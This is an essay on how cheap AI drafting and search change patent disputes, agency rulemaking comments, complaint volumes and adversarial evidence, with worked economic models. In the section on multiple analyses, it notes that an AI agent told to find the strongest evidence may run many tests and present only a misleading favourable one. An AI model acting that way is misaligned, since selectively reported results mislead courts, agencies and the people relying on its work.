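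Companies that make complicated products become more exposed to serious claims. A phone contains thousands of patented features, and its manufacturer could never afford to check them all. Most patent owners couldn't afford to check phones for infringement either, which protected the manufacturer. When comparing patents with products is cheap, the manufacturer loses that protection, but it can also find risky patents earlier and design around them.

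### Can a machine publish an idea first?

A company worried about future patents can also try to create prior art. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a project whose software recombined phrases from US patents and published millions of the resulting texts. Reben hoped to make the ideas in them unpatentable. Most of the texts were nonsense, but each cost almost nothing to publish, and one might describe a later invention.

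Language models can write sensible descriptions of inventions, but they can't cover every possible one. An invention with eight features, each with 50 known alternatives, has about 39 trillion versions. Publishing them all at a hundredth of a cent each would cost nearly $4 billion and would still miss any invention with a feature nobody had thought to list. But at the same rate, publishing 100,000 variations on a competitor's latest product would cost $10.

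Under American law, a document can count as prior art even if nobody has read it, but an interested person with ordinary skill must have been able to find it with reasonable diligence. In 1986 an appeals court accepted a single doctoral thesis in a German university library because the library had catalogued it. Three years later the same court refused to count three student theses at an American college because the card index listed them only by title and author. As AI search improves, a reasonably diligent person may be able to find more obscure texts, including texts that other AI systems wrote.

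The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2024) asks whether prior art needs a human author, and whether the volume of AI text could make relevant documents too hard to find. It also questions the presumption that when a document appears to describe a whole invention, what it describes would work, which leaves the applicant to prove otherwise.

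The office does not seem to have issued guidance on AI-generated prior art since then, but in November 2025 it replaced its rules on inventions made with AI. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* treats AI systems as tools and presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. It doesn't determine what counts as public knowledge. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

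The argument for counting unread text as prior art is that a patent rewards someone for telling the public something it didn't have. If anyone could have found the idea with a search, the patent adds little. But a chemist who finds out which of a million listed possible drugs treats a disease has contributed something valuable that wasn't in the list. Dropping the presumption that a description works, for text that no person has checked, would solve much of this problem. A machine's description could still defeat a patent, but the challenger would have to show that it would have worked. Some of the problem would remain, because even a description of a device that doesn't work can help show that a later invention was obvious.

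### The examiner's own AI

Cheap search would do the most good before the USPTO grants a patent. The office receives roughly half a million new applications a year. Adding a $20 AI search to each would cost $10 million, about what one side pays for 28 reviews of electrical or computer patents. But examiners would have to read the results, and their hours are limited.

The office is short of those hours. Its backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The office reduced the backlog by making examiners review more applications, cutting their training and expanding its use of AI search, but the average wait for a final decision still rose by 11%. Yearly attrition among examiners rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and people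 GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union, warned that the changes could keep attrition high and make examination worse.

In one pilot of the office's AI search, applicants could ask for a list of up to ten relevant documents before examination began. By mid-April 2026, only 169 had applied for the 3,200 places, even though the office had waived the $450 fee in March. IPWatchdog quotes an attorney who thought seven of the ten documents on one list "missed the mark by miles" and the other three were barely relevant. That is one person's experience, but the low demand suggests that applicants don't expect much from the lists or don't want bad news so early.

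The USPTO already has more than 20 AI capabilities, is adding more, and is looking for better drafting and search tools (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). The acting commissioner for patents thinks AI agents could shorten review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). If the office uses the time it saves only to clear the backlog, an applicant's AI will still be able to study an application for far longer than the examiner can.

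### When the Board stopped taking cases

Better invalidity searches are of little use if the Patent Trial and Appeal Board won't hear the petitions that rely on them. The share of petitions the USPTO took up fell from 68% in fiscal 2024 to 50% in 2025 and 38% in the nine months to June 2026, according to its *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026).

The fall reflects a change in policy rather than weaker petitions. In early 2025 the office split its decision on whether to take up a petition into two stages, and began to reject many petitions on policy grounds before considering their merits. One new ground was "settled expectations", meaning that a patent had been in force for so long, often more than six years, that its owner could rely on it. A petition could therefore fail because of the patent's age, however strong the evidence against the patent. Unified Patents, which challenges patents on behalf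 of other companies, notes in its *Patent Dispute Report* (2025) that the vast majority of challenged patents are well past six years old. In the nine months to June 2026, the director turned down 407 of 681 petitions, or 60%, at the first stage. The office took up 75% of the petitions it considered on the merits.

Challengers responded by filing fewer petitions. The office received 395 in those nine months, less than half the rate at which it decided petitions in fiscal 2024. Some challengers turned to reexamination, and requests for it rose by 66% in 2025, according to Unified Patents. Anyone can send documents to the office, and an examiner reconsiders the patent, usually hearing only from the owner. This is less adversarial than a Board review, and it suits a challenger whose AI can find good documents but who doesn't want to pay for a long argument.

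Whether the fall in petitions is good depends partly on how many patents should be upheld. Gedlu and Mullin (2026) wrote *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sees the Board as an important defence against weak software patents. C4IP mainly objects to repeated challenges, citing a USPTO study in which 54% of petitions were one of several against the same patent. When an owner wins, the result binds only that challenger and those closely connected to it, so another company can challenge the same patent. This objection will become more serious as petitions get cheaper. An owner who sues 20 companies could face 20 petitions, each with different prior art.

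The policy has since softened. The director, Squires, rejected only 15% of petitions at the first stage in September 2026 (Squires and Duffy, 2026, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*), and on 16 November he returned decisions on the merits to the Board's judges. He says that parties have adapted to his approach. The rejection rate may have fallen partly because challengers no longer file petitions they expect him to reject. A stricter rule, still pending, would limit reviews mostly to claims that nobody has already challenged in court, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports that the rule was under White House review in October.

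These changes make it hard to see any effect of AI on patent suits. Patent owners filed more suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* attribute the rise to the Board's new policies. Phillips and colleagues found no surge in the first four months of 2026. If AI had already made patent suits much cheaper to bring, filings would probably have kept rising.

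### Tests, witnesses and juries

Some patent cases depend on facts that nobody has written down. If a claim covers a plastic that stretches to three times its length, someone has to stretch the defendant's plastic. If the defendant says a shop was selling the same oven in 2012, the defendant needs a surviving oven, a dated invoice or a credible witness. The defendant also has to make that argument in court, because the Board can't cancel a patent based on earlier sales.

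AI can draft an expert's report in minutes, but the expert must adopt its opinions under oath and defend them under questioning by the other side's lawyer. AI drafting lets each side try many theories and keep the one its expert can support. This helps both sides equally, and hired experts may still contradict each other. According to Unified Patents, the patent office's new grounds for rejecting petitions in 2025 included how far a petition relied on expert testimony, so relying heavily on an expert could hurt a petition's chances at the Board.

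Juries decide many of the largest cases. Above the Law's *3 IP Takeaways From The Lex Machina 2025 Litigation Damages Report* (2025) notes that average and median patent awards have kept rising. Larger awards give both sides more reason to spend. AI can help lawyers rehearse, but after hearing about an unfamiliar technology for perhaps a week, jurors still have to decide whether the inventor is telling the truth and what the invention is worth.

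## What happens to agencies that must read and answer every filing?

A US agency that is writing a rule usually can't set comments aside the way the USPTO can turn down a petition without ruling on the evidence in it. Under notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones. When AI makes comments easy to write, the agency gets more work and has few ways to refuse it.

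### From proposal to lawsuit

Suppose that after several bakery fires, a federal safety agency wants every new commercial oven to have a second thermostat. It publishes the proposal with its reasons and the main data behind it. The public then has a fixed period to comment, often 60 days, and the agency posts the comments in an online docket. After staff read them, the agency may drop the rule or issue it, with or without changes. If it issues the rule, it has to explain the rule's basis and purpose. The law requires a "concise" statement, but for a major rule the explanation can run to hundreds of pages, many of them answers to comments.

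People harmed by the rule can then sue. Courts expect the agency to show that it considered and responded to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Roughly, a comment is significant if it would, if true, give the agency a reason to change the rule. For example, the agency would have to answer a comment that the second thermostat fails above 300 degrees, but not one that only says "leave our bakers alone."

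An agency can lose in court because it left one objection unanswered. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heating rule for smoked whitefish, partly because the agency had never answered the objection that the required heat would make the fish unsellable. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut smog that drifts between states. Commenters had asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some of its 23 states dropped out, and five justices thought the EPA had probably not given a proper answer. The other four doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly enough to require an answer.

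The agency can't fix such a gap by giving a good answer in court, because judges consider only the reasons it gave when it made the rule. If they strike the rule down, the agency may have to repeat much of the process.

### A million letters or two thousand points

Identical letters take an agency fairly little work to answer. If a million people send the same letter about ovens, software groups the copies and the agency writes one reply.

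Suppose AI helps 500 bakeries, manufacturers and safety groups each send a different technical comment that makes four points. If a specialist needs three hours to check and answer each point, the 2,000 points take 6,000 hours, which is more than three years of one person's work. Many of the points will overlap, but someone has to read them closely to find out which.

The more points an agency has to answer, the more likely it is also to miss one. If it deals properly with 99.9% of points, it has a 90% chance of answering all of them when there are 100, but only a 14% chance when there are 2,000. Courts won't always strike down a rule over one miss, since judges can decide that it made no difference. But the rule's opponents can use AI to compare every comment with every answer, which makes them more likely to find the miss.

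### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

The broadband industry paid for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. It spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The money went to marketing firms that had promised to sign up real supporters but mostly invented them. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* notes that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.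 Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and returned profits, and three more later paid $615,000, according to the New York State Office of the Attorney General's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*. On the other side of the debate, one college student in California submitted about 7.7 million comments, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports.

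The FCC went ahead with its repeal of net neutrality rules, and its legal problems came from a few detailed comments. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), an appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the agency. One was public safety, which local governments had raised in their comments and the FCC had not properly addressed.

In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier wrote that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine. They were worried about fake public support, but for an agency with a duty to answer, AI's ability to write many distinct and technically detailed objections may matter more. A trade association can put 300 separate objections in one filing under its own name.

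### Advice from before ChatGPT

The Administrative Conference of the United States adopted its advice on public comments in June 2021, and agencies are free to ignore it. For mass letters, the Conference recommends a shared tool that groups duplicates, and suggests that organisers send one letter with many signatures. An agency may post a single example of an identical letter, as long as it still reports the full count. When an agency finds comments written by software, it should flag them or store them separately where feasible, and say so if it relies on any of them in the final rule. The Conference also suggests tests to check that a commenter is human. People should be able to report comments that others sent in their name and have them removed or made anonymous.

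These measures suit the 2017 docket better than the one an agency would get today. Software that groups duplicates is little help when 500 comments make different arguments, and a test that checks whether the commenter is human doesn't stop a real person from pasting in AI-written text. The agency also still has to answer the comments it flags.

Computer-generated comments now look more useful than the Conference expected in 2021, when it reasonably predicted that they would carry limited information, or at least a different kind. If AI finds an arithmetic error in the agency's cost estimate, the correction is as useful as one from an economist, because staff can check it. Authorship matters more when a comment reports an experience, such as a baker's account of a fire, because staff usually can't check it.

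### Has anyone documented an AI comment campaign?

The best-known recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have moved buyers from gas heaters towards electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that the comment campaign was organised by a consultant at a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas utility's parent company. He used CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns.

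Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, and people whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply.

It isn't clear that AI wrote any of these comments. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation carried by Government Technology described CiviClick as powered by AI, but the company's chief executive denies using AI to write them. According to Planning Magazine, the agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written them either. Takemura describes similar doubts about emails to county commissioners in North Carolina and to air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten supposed senders denied writing.

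All three campaigns seem to have relied on the number of comments, as in 2017. The South Coast board could vote the rules down because they looked unpopular, whether or not the letters contained a good argument. This tactic works on elected or appointed boards but less well in a federal rulemaking, where the agency has to give reasons for its decision.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey of AI-assisted filings. From 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, it identifies 84 cases in which demand had surged and an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI. These include German environmental consultations and Japan's consultation on its energy plan. Filings became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. In the other eight of the 84, only the number of filings rose. In the German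 social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The survey can't show that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT was released. It probably also exaggerates the share of cases with longer filings, because officials can recognise AI from a wordy letter but not from a ticked box. Still, Schmitz and colleagues argue reasonably that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

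### Objections and complaints in Britain

A British council deciding whether to allow a new building has to consider objections on planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, and overlooking a relevant one can lead to a court challenge. Objector, a service launched in 2025, offered to search a planning application for such grounds and draft the objection for £45, far less than a planning consultant would charge. National figures on AI-written objections don't seem to exist. But the services where Schmitz and colleagues found responses growing longer and more numerous include English consultations on local plans, which set out where a council will allow building.

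Ombudsmen are independent bodies that investigate complaints about public services. The number of complaints they considered rose by 16% to 42% from 2022–23 to 2024–25, depending on the scheme, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). Three of the six ombudsman schemes had noticed more complaints written with AI.

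The rise then accelerated in England. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints about councils and social care in 2025–26, up 33% in a year, according to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. The ombudsman blames failing services and doesn't mention AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial. None of the bodies seems to have formally studied whether AI is contributing.

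Failing services probably explain part of the increase. Ombudsmen still upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints in 2024–25, which the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman sees as a sign that people are raising real problems. But these rates mostly cover cases that an ombudsman chose to investigate. The council ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints in 2025–26 and investigated 4,335 of them (Local Government Lawyer, *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services*). A large rise in weak complaints could leave the uphold rate unchanged if staff rejected most of them at the first stage.

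The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, offers a clearer hint about AI's effect, because the office says chatbots are referring people to it. Complaints rose by 54% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, while inquiries opened by the office rose by 19%. The share of complaints that led to an inquiry therefore fell by almost a quarter. Either the average complaint got weaker or the office didn't have enough staff to pursue all the good ones.

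Local officials mostly complain about the extra work. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales has described a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. Freedom of information officers say that AI-written requests often misquote the law and need clarification before anyone can answer them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees such requests, published guidance on the problem in May 2026 (Eichler, 2026, *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests*).

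### Agencies with AI of their own

In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the government responded by introducing AI tools. Most of these tools handle one step, such as sorting the opinions in a large set of comments. The British government built Consult, which groups consultation responses by theme, and first used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government estimated that officials spend 75,000 days a year on this kind of analysis.

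Grouping comments by theme is enough when a minister wants to know what people think. An American agency also has to find the one comment among thousands that makes a damaging technical point, and that comment may not fit any theme. If AI summarises it as "concerns about cost", the agency could answer the wrong objection.

Planning departments in England are also getting help with applications from two AI tools that the government introduced in June 2026, according to Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026). An objector, a developer and the council may therefore soon all be using AI on the same application. A London Assembly committee is investigating how AI is changing planning in the capital (London Assembly, *How is AI being used in planning in London?*).

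AI can sort comments and also draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. Even if AI drafts the rule, the comments and the answers, officials still have to decide which objections are right and give reasons that hold up in court. An invented fact in a reply could therefore cause as much trouble as a missing reply.

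### Longer paperwork from companies

Even before AI, companies had to file long documents with regulators. An application to sell a new drug can run to more than 100,000 pages. The median annual report of an American public company grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Cheaper drafting will probably make these documents longer, because a company may be sued for leaving out a risk, while an extra paragraph costs it little.

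US lawmakers have tried to limit the length of environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a major project's effects before approving it, and projects with the most serious effects need an environmental impact statement. The company that wants to build often pays for the statement, and since 2023 the law has let companies write it themselves under the agency's supervision. Final statements issued from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies wrote so much partly because opponents could sue over omissions.

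In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limits don't count citations or appendices. A company can therefore use AI to write a 5,000-page appendix of modelling, which opponents have to search for mistakes and the agency has to check.

A Supreme Court decision may shorten the reviews more than the page limits do. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a Utah railway whose environmental review had reached 3,600 pages. The Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail is enough. If lower courts follow it, extra pages will protect agencies less in court, so agencies will have less reason to ask companies for them.

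### Persuade the agency or save the money for court?

A company that dislikes a proposed rule can spend money on persuading the agency or keep it for a lawsuit. *The Allocation of Resources by Interest Groups* (de Figueiredo and de Figueiredo, 2002) models this choice. Two groups want opposite policies, and each has a fixed budget. They first compete to offer the regulator things it values, such as research it would otherwise have to pay for or the prospect of a job. The group that dislikes the result can then sue, and both spend whatever they have left on the case.

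Without courts, the richer group always wins, but its opponent's budget limits how much it can ask for. If one group has $10 million and the other has $7 million, the policy moves as far from the regulator's preference as it would if the richer group had $3 million and no opponent. If their budgets are equal, the regulator chooses the policy it prefers.

The possibility of a lawsuit makes the richer group hold money back. When its opponent has no money at all, the amount it saves for court is

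(α + √(ln k²)) / β, where k = 2qβ / √(2π)

Here α is the judges' bias towards the old policy, β is how strongly spending sways them, and q is the distance between the old policy and the one the regulator prefers. Suppose a manufacturer has $3 million, and each $1 million spent on the agency would move the regulator one step in its favour. Suppose also that α is 0.5, β is 1 for each $1 million, and q is two steps, with the old policy on the side away from the manufacturer. The manufacturer then spends $1.53 million on the agency and saves about $1.47 million for court. It gets a policy about one and a half steps in its favour, compared with three if nobody could sue, and has a 17% chance of losing that policy in court. The threat of a lawsuit therefore restrains a rich company even when its opponent has no money.

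In the formula, the amount the manufacturer saves for court doesn't depend on its total budget. With $6 million, it would still save $1.47 million for court and spend the other $4.53 million on the agency. Cheap AI labour works somewhat like a bigger budget, so under the model, agencies would probably receive nearly all of the extra effort. This holds only within a certain range of budgets, and only if the regulator wants what the AI produces, which is more likely for a careful safety study than for a 5,000-page appendix.

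The model also treats lobbying and litigation as partial substitutes, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. But in notice and comment, the same work often serves both. Courts generally won't consider an objection that nobody raised with the agency, so a company that may sue later has to put its arguments in a comment first. De Figueiredo and de Figueiredo acknowledge that the written record can matter in court, but leave this out of their model. When lawyers had to write every objection, a company would usually pick its best ones. With AI, it can file all of them in case one helps in court, which gives the agency still more to answer.

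### Better information or slower decisions?

Agencies should learn most from AI-assisted comments when they come from a side that used to be missing. In a 2011 study, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner and two colleagues examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry wrote more than 80% of the comments, and public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. On the other half, the agency heard industry's account of the costs with little or no organised opposition. A small environmental group that used AI to check industry's figures could tell the EPA something it would otherwise have missed.

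Further comments probably become less useful quickly once both sides have taken part. The oven rule may have ten real flaws, and the first 50 good comments might find nine of them. The next 450 would mostly repeat those nine in different words or raise points that turn out to be wrong. Staff would still have to check them all, because the tenth flaw could be described in any of them.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has slowed American rulemaking. British complaints bodies have coped better than their warnings might suggest. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales reports that it received a record number of complaints in 2025–26 but closed 29% more than the year before. Schmitz and colleagues likewise describe the strain so far as moderate. But an ombudsman can reject a weak complaint with a short letter, while an American agency may have to defend its answer to a weak comment in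 court.

Some commenters also want the delay. If the second thermostat would cost manufacturers $2 million a month, they save $2 million for every month the agency spends answering comments, even if it rejects every argument. Environmental groups have the same incentive to delay when an agency proposes to repeal a rule they like. So agencies will probably get better information, mostly from the early comments, but take longer to decide with every new point they have to answer.

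An agency under enough pressure may try to avoid taking comments. The law lets it skip them for "good cause", an exception meant mainly for emergencies and cases where comments would serve no purpose. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful. An agency can also issue guidance, which doesn't need public comment because it isn't formally binding, though companies often follow it. If AI-written comments push agencies towards these alternatives, agencies will decide faster but hear less from the public than they did before AI.

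## Does more argument from both sides lead to more accurate decisions?

Whether an agency that skips public comment makes worse decisions depends on how much it would have learned from the comments. Economists have studied how much courts learn from opposing parties since the 1980s. Their models give good reason to expect opposing parties to bring out the truth, as long as the adjudicator can check what each side presents and has time to take it in.

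### How opponents reveal the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) begins with a seller who knows everything about a product and a buyer who knows nothing. The seller can withhold information but can't lie, because the buyer can check anything the seller discloses. A sophisticated buyer still learns the truth by assuming the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. If an advertisement doesn't give an oven's energy rating, the buyer assumes the lowest one, so any seller with a better rating has a reason to publish it.

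This only works if the buyer knows what the seller might be hiding. But a naive decision maker, who believes the evidence presented, can do just as well when two informed parties want opposite things. Suppose the fire cost the bakery $60,000. If the judge is inclined to award $40,000 after the first few documents, the bakery gains by producing more repair bills. If the judge is inclined to award $80,000, the manufacturer gains by showing that some of the equipment survived. One side always has a reason to produce more evidence until the judge reaches $60,000.

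The judge must be able to verify what the parties disclose. For each relevant fact, at least one party must also know it, be able to prove it and gain by revealing it. Cheap AI labour helps because a party is more likely to know what is in its own files, and a fact worth $500 to its case is worth presenting if it costs $5 to find. AI can't help if a fire destroyed the only record.

Sometimes both parties would rather hide the same fact. Suppose a competitor is suing the oven manufacturer over a browning camera, and the manufacturer has a similar patent of its own. The 2007 German thesis could invalidate both patents, so the manufacturer may prefer to settle without mentioning it. Other companies then keep paying for patents that the patent office should not have granted.

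Shin finds in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that an arbitrator does better by hearing both parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Part of the reason is that when a party would probably have had a document that helped its case, the arbitrator can hold its failure to produce one against it. Cheap search should strengthen this inference, since a party can no longer plausibly say that looking was too expensive.

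### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

A court could instead pay one neutral person to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it may be hard to make that person search properly. The judge can't see how hard anyone searches, so in the paper's main model pay depends on the decision. An investigator who finds equally strong evidence for both sides is paid the same as one who finds nothing, because the judge makes the same decision in both cases.

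Suppose a search on behalf of either side takes $1,000 of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. An advocate who gets a bonus only for winning earns it when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make the search worthwhile, so two advocates cost an average of $2,000 in bonuses.

A single investigator gets a bonus whenever the evidence favours one side. After one search, the chance of a bonus is 40%. A second search, for the other side, raises the chance to only 48%, because a second discovery may cancel the first. The bonus therefore has to be $12,500 to make the second search worth $1,000 to the investigator, who then receives $6,000 on average. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus is large enough to make the second search worthwhile.

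Cheap AI weakens this argument for advocates. At $10 a search, the advocates cost $20 and the investigator $60, a difference that hardly matters to a court. A court could also read an AI agent's search log instead of judging the agent's effort by the result. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

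Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, also find that the adversarial procedure reaches any given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But in their model, each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate, which can lead to large inequalities. That limit should matter less when investigating costs very little.

### Can one-sided evidence correct a biased jury?

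In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that starts with a bias and treats each side's hand-picked evidence as if it were a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the service reports on an oven blame the thermostat, and that the bakery should get the same share of $100,000. The jury sets the bakery's share by the proportion of reports in evidence that blame the thermostat. Each side pays someone $100 to read a report, and presents only those that help its case. Since three in four reports help the bakery, it spends about $133 to find each one it can use, while the manufacturer spends $400. At those costs, the contest model predicts that the bakery will present about 141 reports and the manufacturer about 47.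 The jury then awards the bakery $75,000, which is correct, although neither side tried to give the jury a fair sample.

If AI lets both sides read a report for $1 instead of $100, each side presents a hundred times as many reports and the award stays the same. The lower price makes more difference when the jury is biased. Suppose the jurors start out as if they had already seen 200 reports blaming the thermostat. At $100 a report, the bakery presents nothing, the manufacturer presents about 24 reports, and the award is about $89,000. At $1 a report, both sides present thousands, and the award returns to $75,000.

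The result also depends on both sides paying similar prices. If the jury is unbiased but only the manufacturer can read reports for $1, the award falls to about $2,900. And no real jury could get through the nearly 19,000 reports that the two sides would present at the lower price.

### When the judge can hear only two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener with very little time. Both sides already know all the facts, so more research wouldn't help either party, and accuracy depends entirely on the rules of the debate.

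In the oven case, suppose five points are in dispute: the thermostat, the wiring, the bakery's maintenance, the warnings in the manual and where the fire started. Each point favours one side or the other, which makes 32 possible combinations. All the points count equally, and the side with at least three should win. The judge has time for two arguments. A party can't lie about which side a point favours, but it can choose which of the points in its favour to raise.

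If the bakery wins whenever it can prove any two points, the judge gets ten of the 32 combinations wrong, because the bakery wins every time it has exactly two good points. A better rule puts the thermostat, wiring and maintenance in one group and the other two points in another, and requires the bakery to prove two points from the same group. A bakery with three good points can always do this, and the judge gets only four combinations wrong. If the two sides instead make one argument each at the same time, the judge gets five wrong even under the best possible rule.

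The most accurate procedure has the bakery speak first and the manufacturer reply. It makes three mistakes under this rule:

| The bakery's argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | Wiring |
| Wiring | Maintenance, or where the fire started |
| Maintenance | Warnings |
| Warnings | Wiring, or where the fire started |
| Where the fire started | Thermostat or warnings |

If the bakery is right only about the thermostat and the maintenance, the manufacturer has a winning reply to either point, so the bakery loses, as it should. If the bakery is right about the thermostat, the warnings and where the fire started, it wins by raising where the fire started, because the manufacturer has no answer to that. The judge wrongly sides with the bakery if it is right only about the thermostat and the wiring, or only about the maintenance and the warnings. The third mistake is to rule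 against the bakery when it is right about the thermostat, the maintenance and where the fire started.

Under this rule, a point about maintenance doesn't rebut one about the thermostat, or vice versa, although the two count equally. If the manufacturer answers the thermostat argument with maintenance, the judge can infer that it probably couldn't prove the wiring was sound. People seem to reason a little like this already. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to rebut a report about Tuesday's television with an equally good report about either Wednesday or Thursday, 69% chose Wednesday.

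No court would adopt a table like this one, and simpler rules do worse. If the manufacturer only has to answer with a point from the same group as the bakery's, the judge makes seven mistakes, compared with four when the bakery speaks alone under the grouping rule. Hearing a second side can therefore make decisions less accurate if the rules for replies are poor.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule under which the judge makes no mistakes. The bakery names three points that it says are in its favour, and the manufacturer wins if it can disprove one of them. The judge checks only one argument, because the manufacturer finds the weakest claim. The rule works only if the opponent can find the false claim, so it would fail against an obfuscated argument, which is known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

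### A hundred analyses and one result

Parties in these models can hide evidence but can't make it up. With statistics, a party can also produce misleading evidence without making anything up, by running many tests and presenting only one that favours it. Suppose the oven is no more likely to catch fire than rival ovens. The bakery's AI can compare fire rates by year, region, kitchen size and other factors. If it runs 100 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that the oven is more dangerous, about five will do so. The chance that at least one will is 99.4%. The bakery's expert can then present one of those results and describe it accurately.

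Few parties would have paid for a hundred analyses at $5,000 each, but any party can afford them at a few cents each. A party might run that many without meaning to mislead anyone, because an agent told to find the strongest evidence may keep trying. Real analyses often share the same data, so the number of false successes varies more from case to case, though it still averages five in a hundred.

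The manufacturer can't expose this from the one successful test, because the bakery could show the judge the same kind of result if the oven really were dangerous. In that case, if each test had an 80% chance of detecting the danger, about 80 of the 100 would succeed. So the manufacturer needs a list of every analysis the bakery ran, with the results. The judge could then apply a stricter standard to each test. If a false claim can pass each test only 0.05% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one of the 100 stays below 5%.

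If the manufacturer has the data but not the list, it can run its own variations and show that most of them find nothing. It can't do that if the data are secret or come from a physical test that nobody can repeat. The American rules help only partly. They require testifying experts to disclose the facts and data they considered, but normally protect their drafts and most of the work of consultants who won't testify. A consultant can therefore run 100 analyses, and the testifying expert can repeat only the one that worked.

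The manufacturer can also search for the opposite result. If the oven is no different from its rivals, about five of its 100 tests will make it look unusually safe. If the oven is as dangerous as in the earlier example, the manufacturer will almost never find such a result by luck. So when two experts contradict each other, the data may show very little. This inference is less reliable when each expert can choose a method that favours their own side.

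Some judges may respond to conflicting experts by choosing the midpoint between their estimates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with an ideal investigator who takes the average of a sample, and finds that neither is always better. If reasonable estimates of the bakery's loss are spread evenly between $40,000 and $80,000, the midpoint of the two extremes is also the average. But if most methods give about $50,000 and one unusual method gives $300,000, an AI that tries every method will find the unusual one, and a judge who chooses the midpoint between $300,000 and the manufacturer's $40,000 will award $170,000. When analyses were expensive, the bakery would probably have tried only two or three methods and missed the unusual one.

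### What do experiments show about experts?

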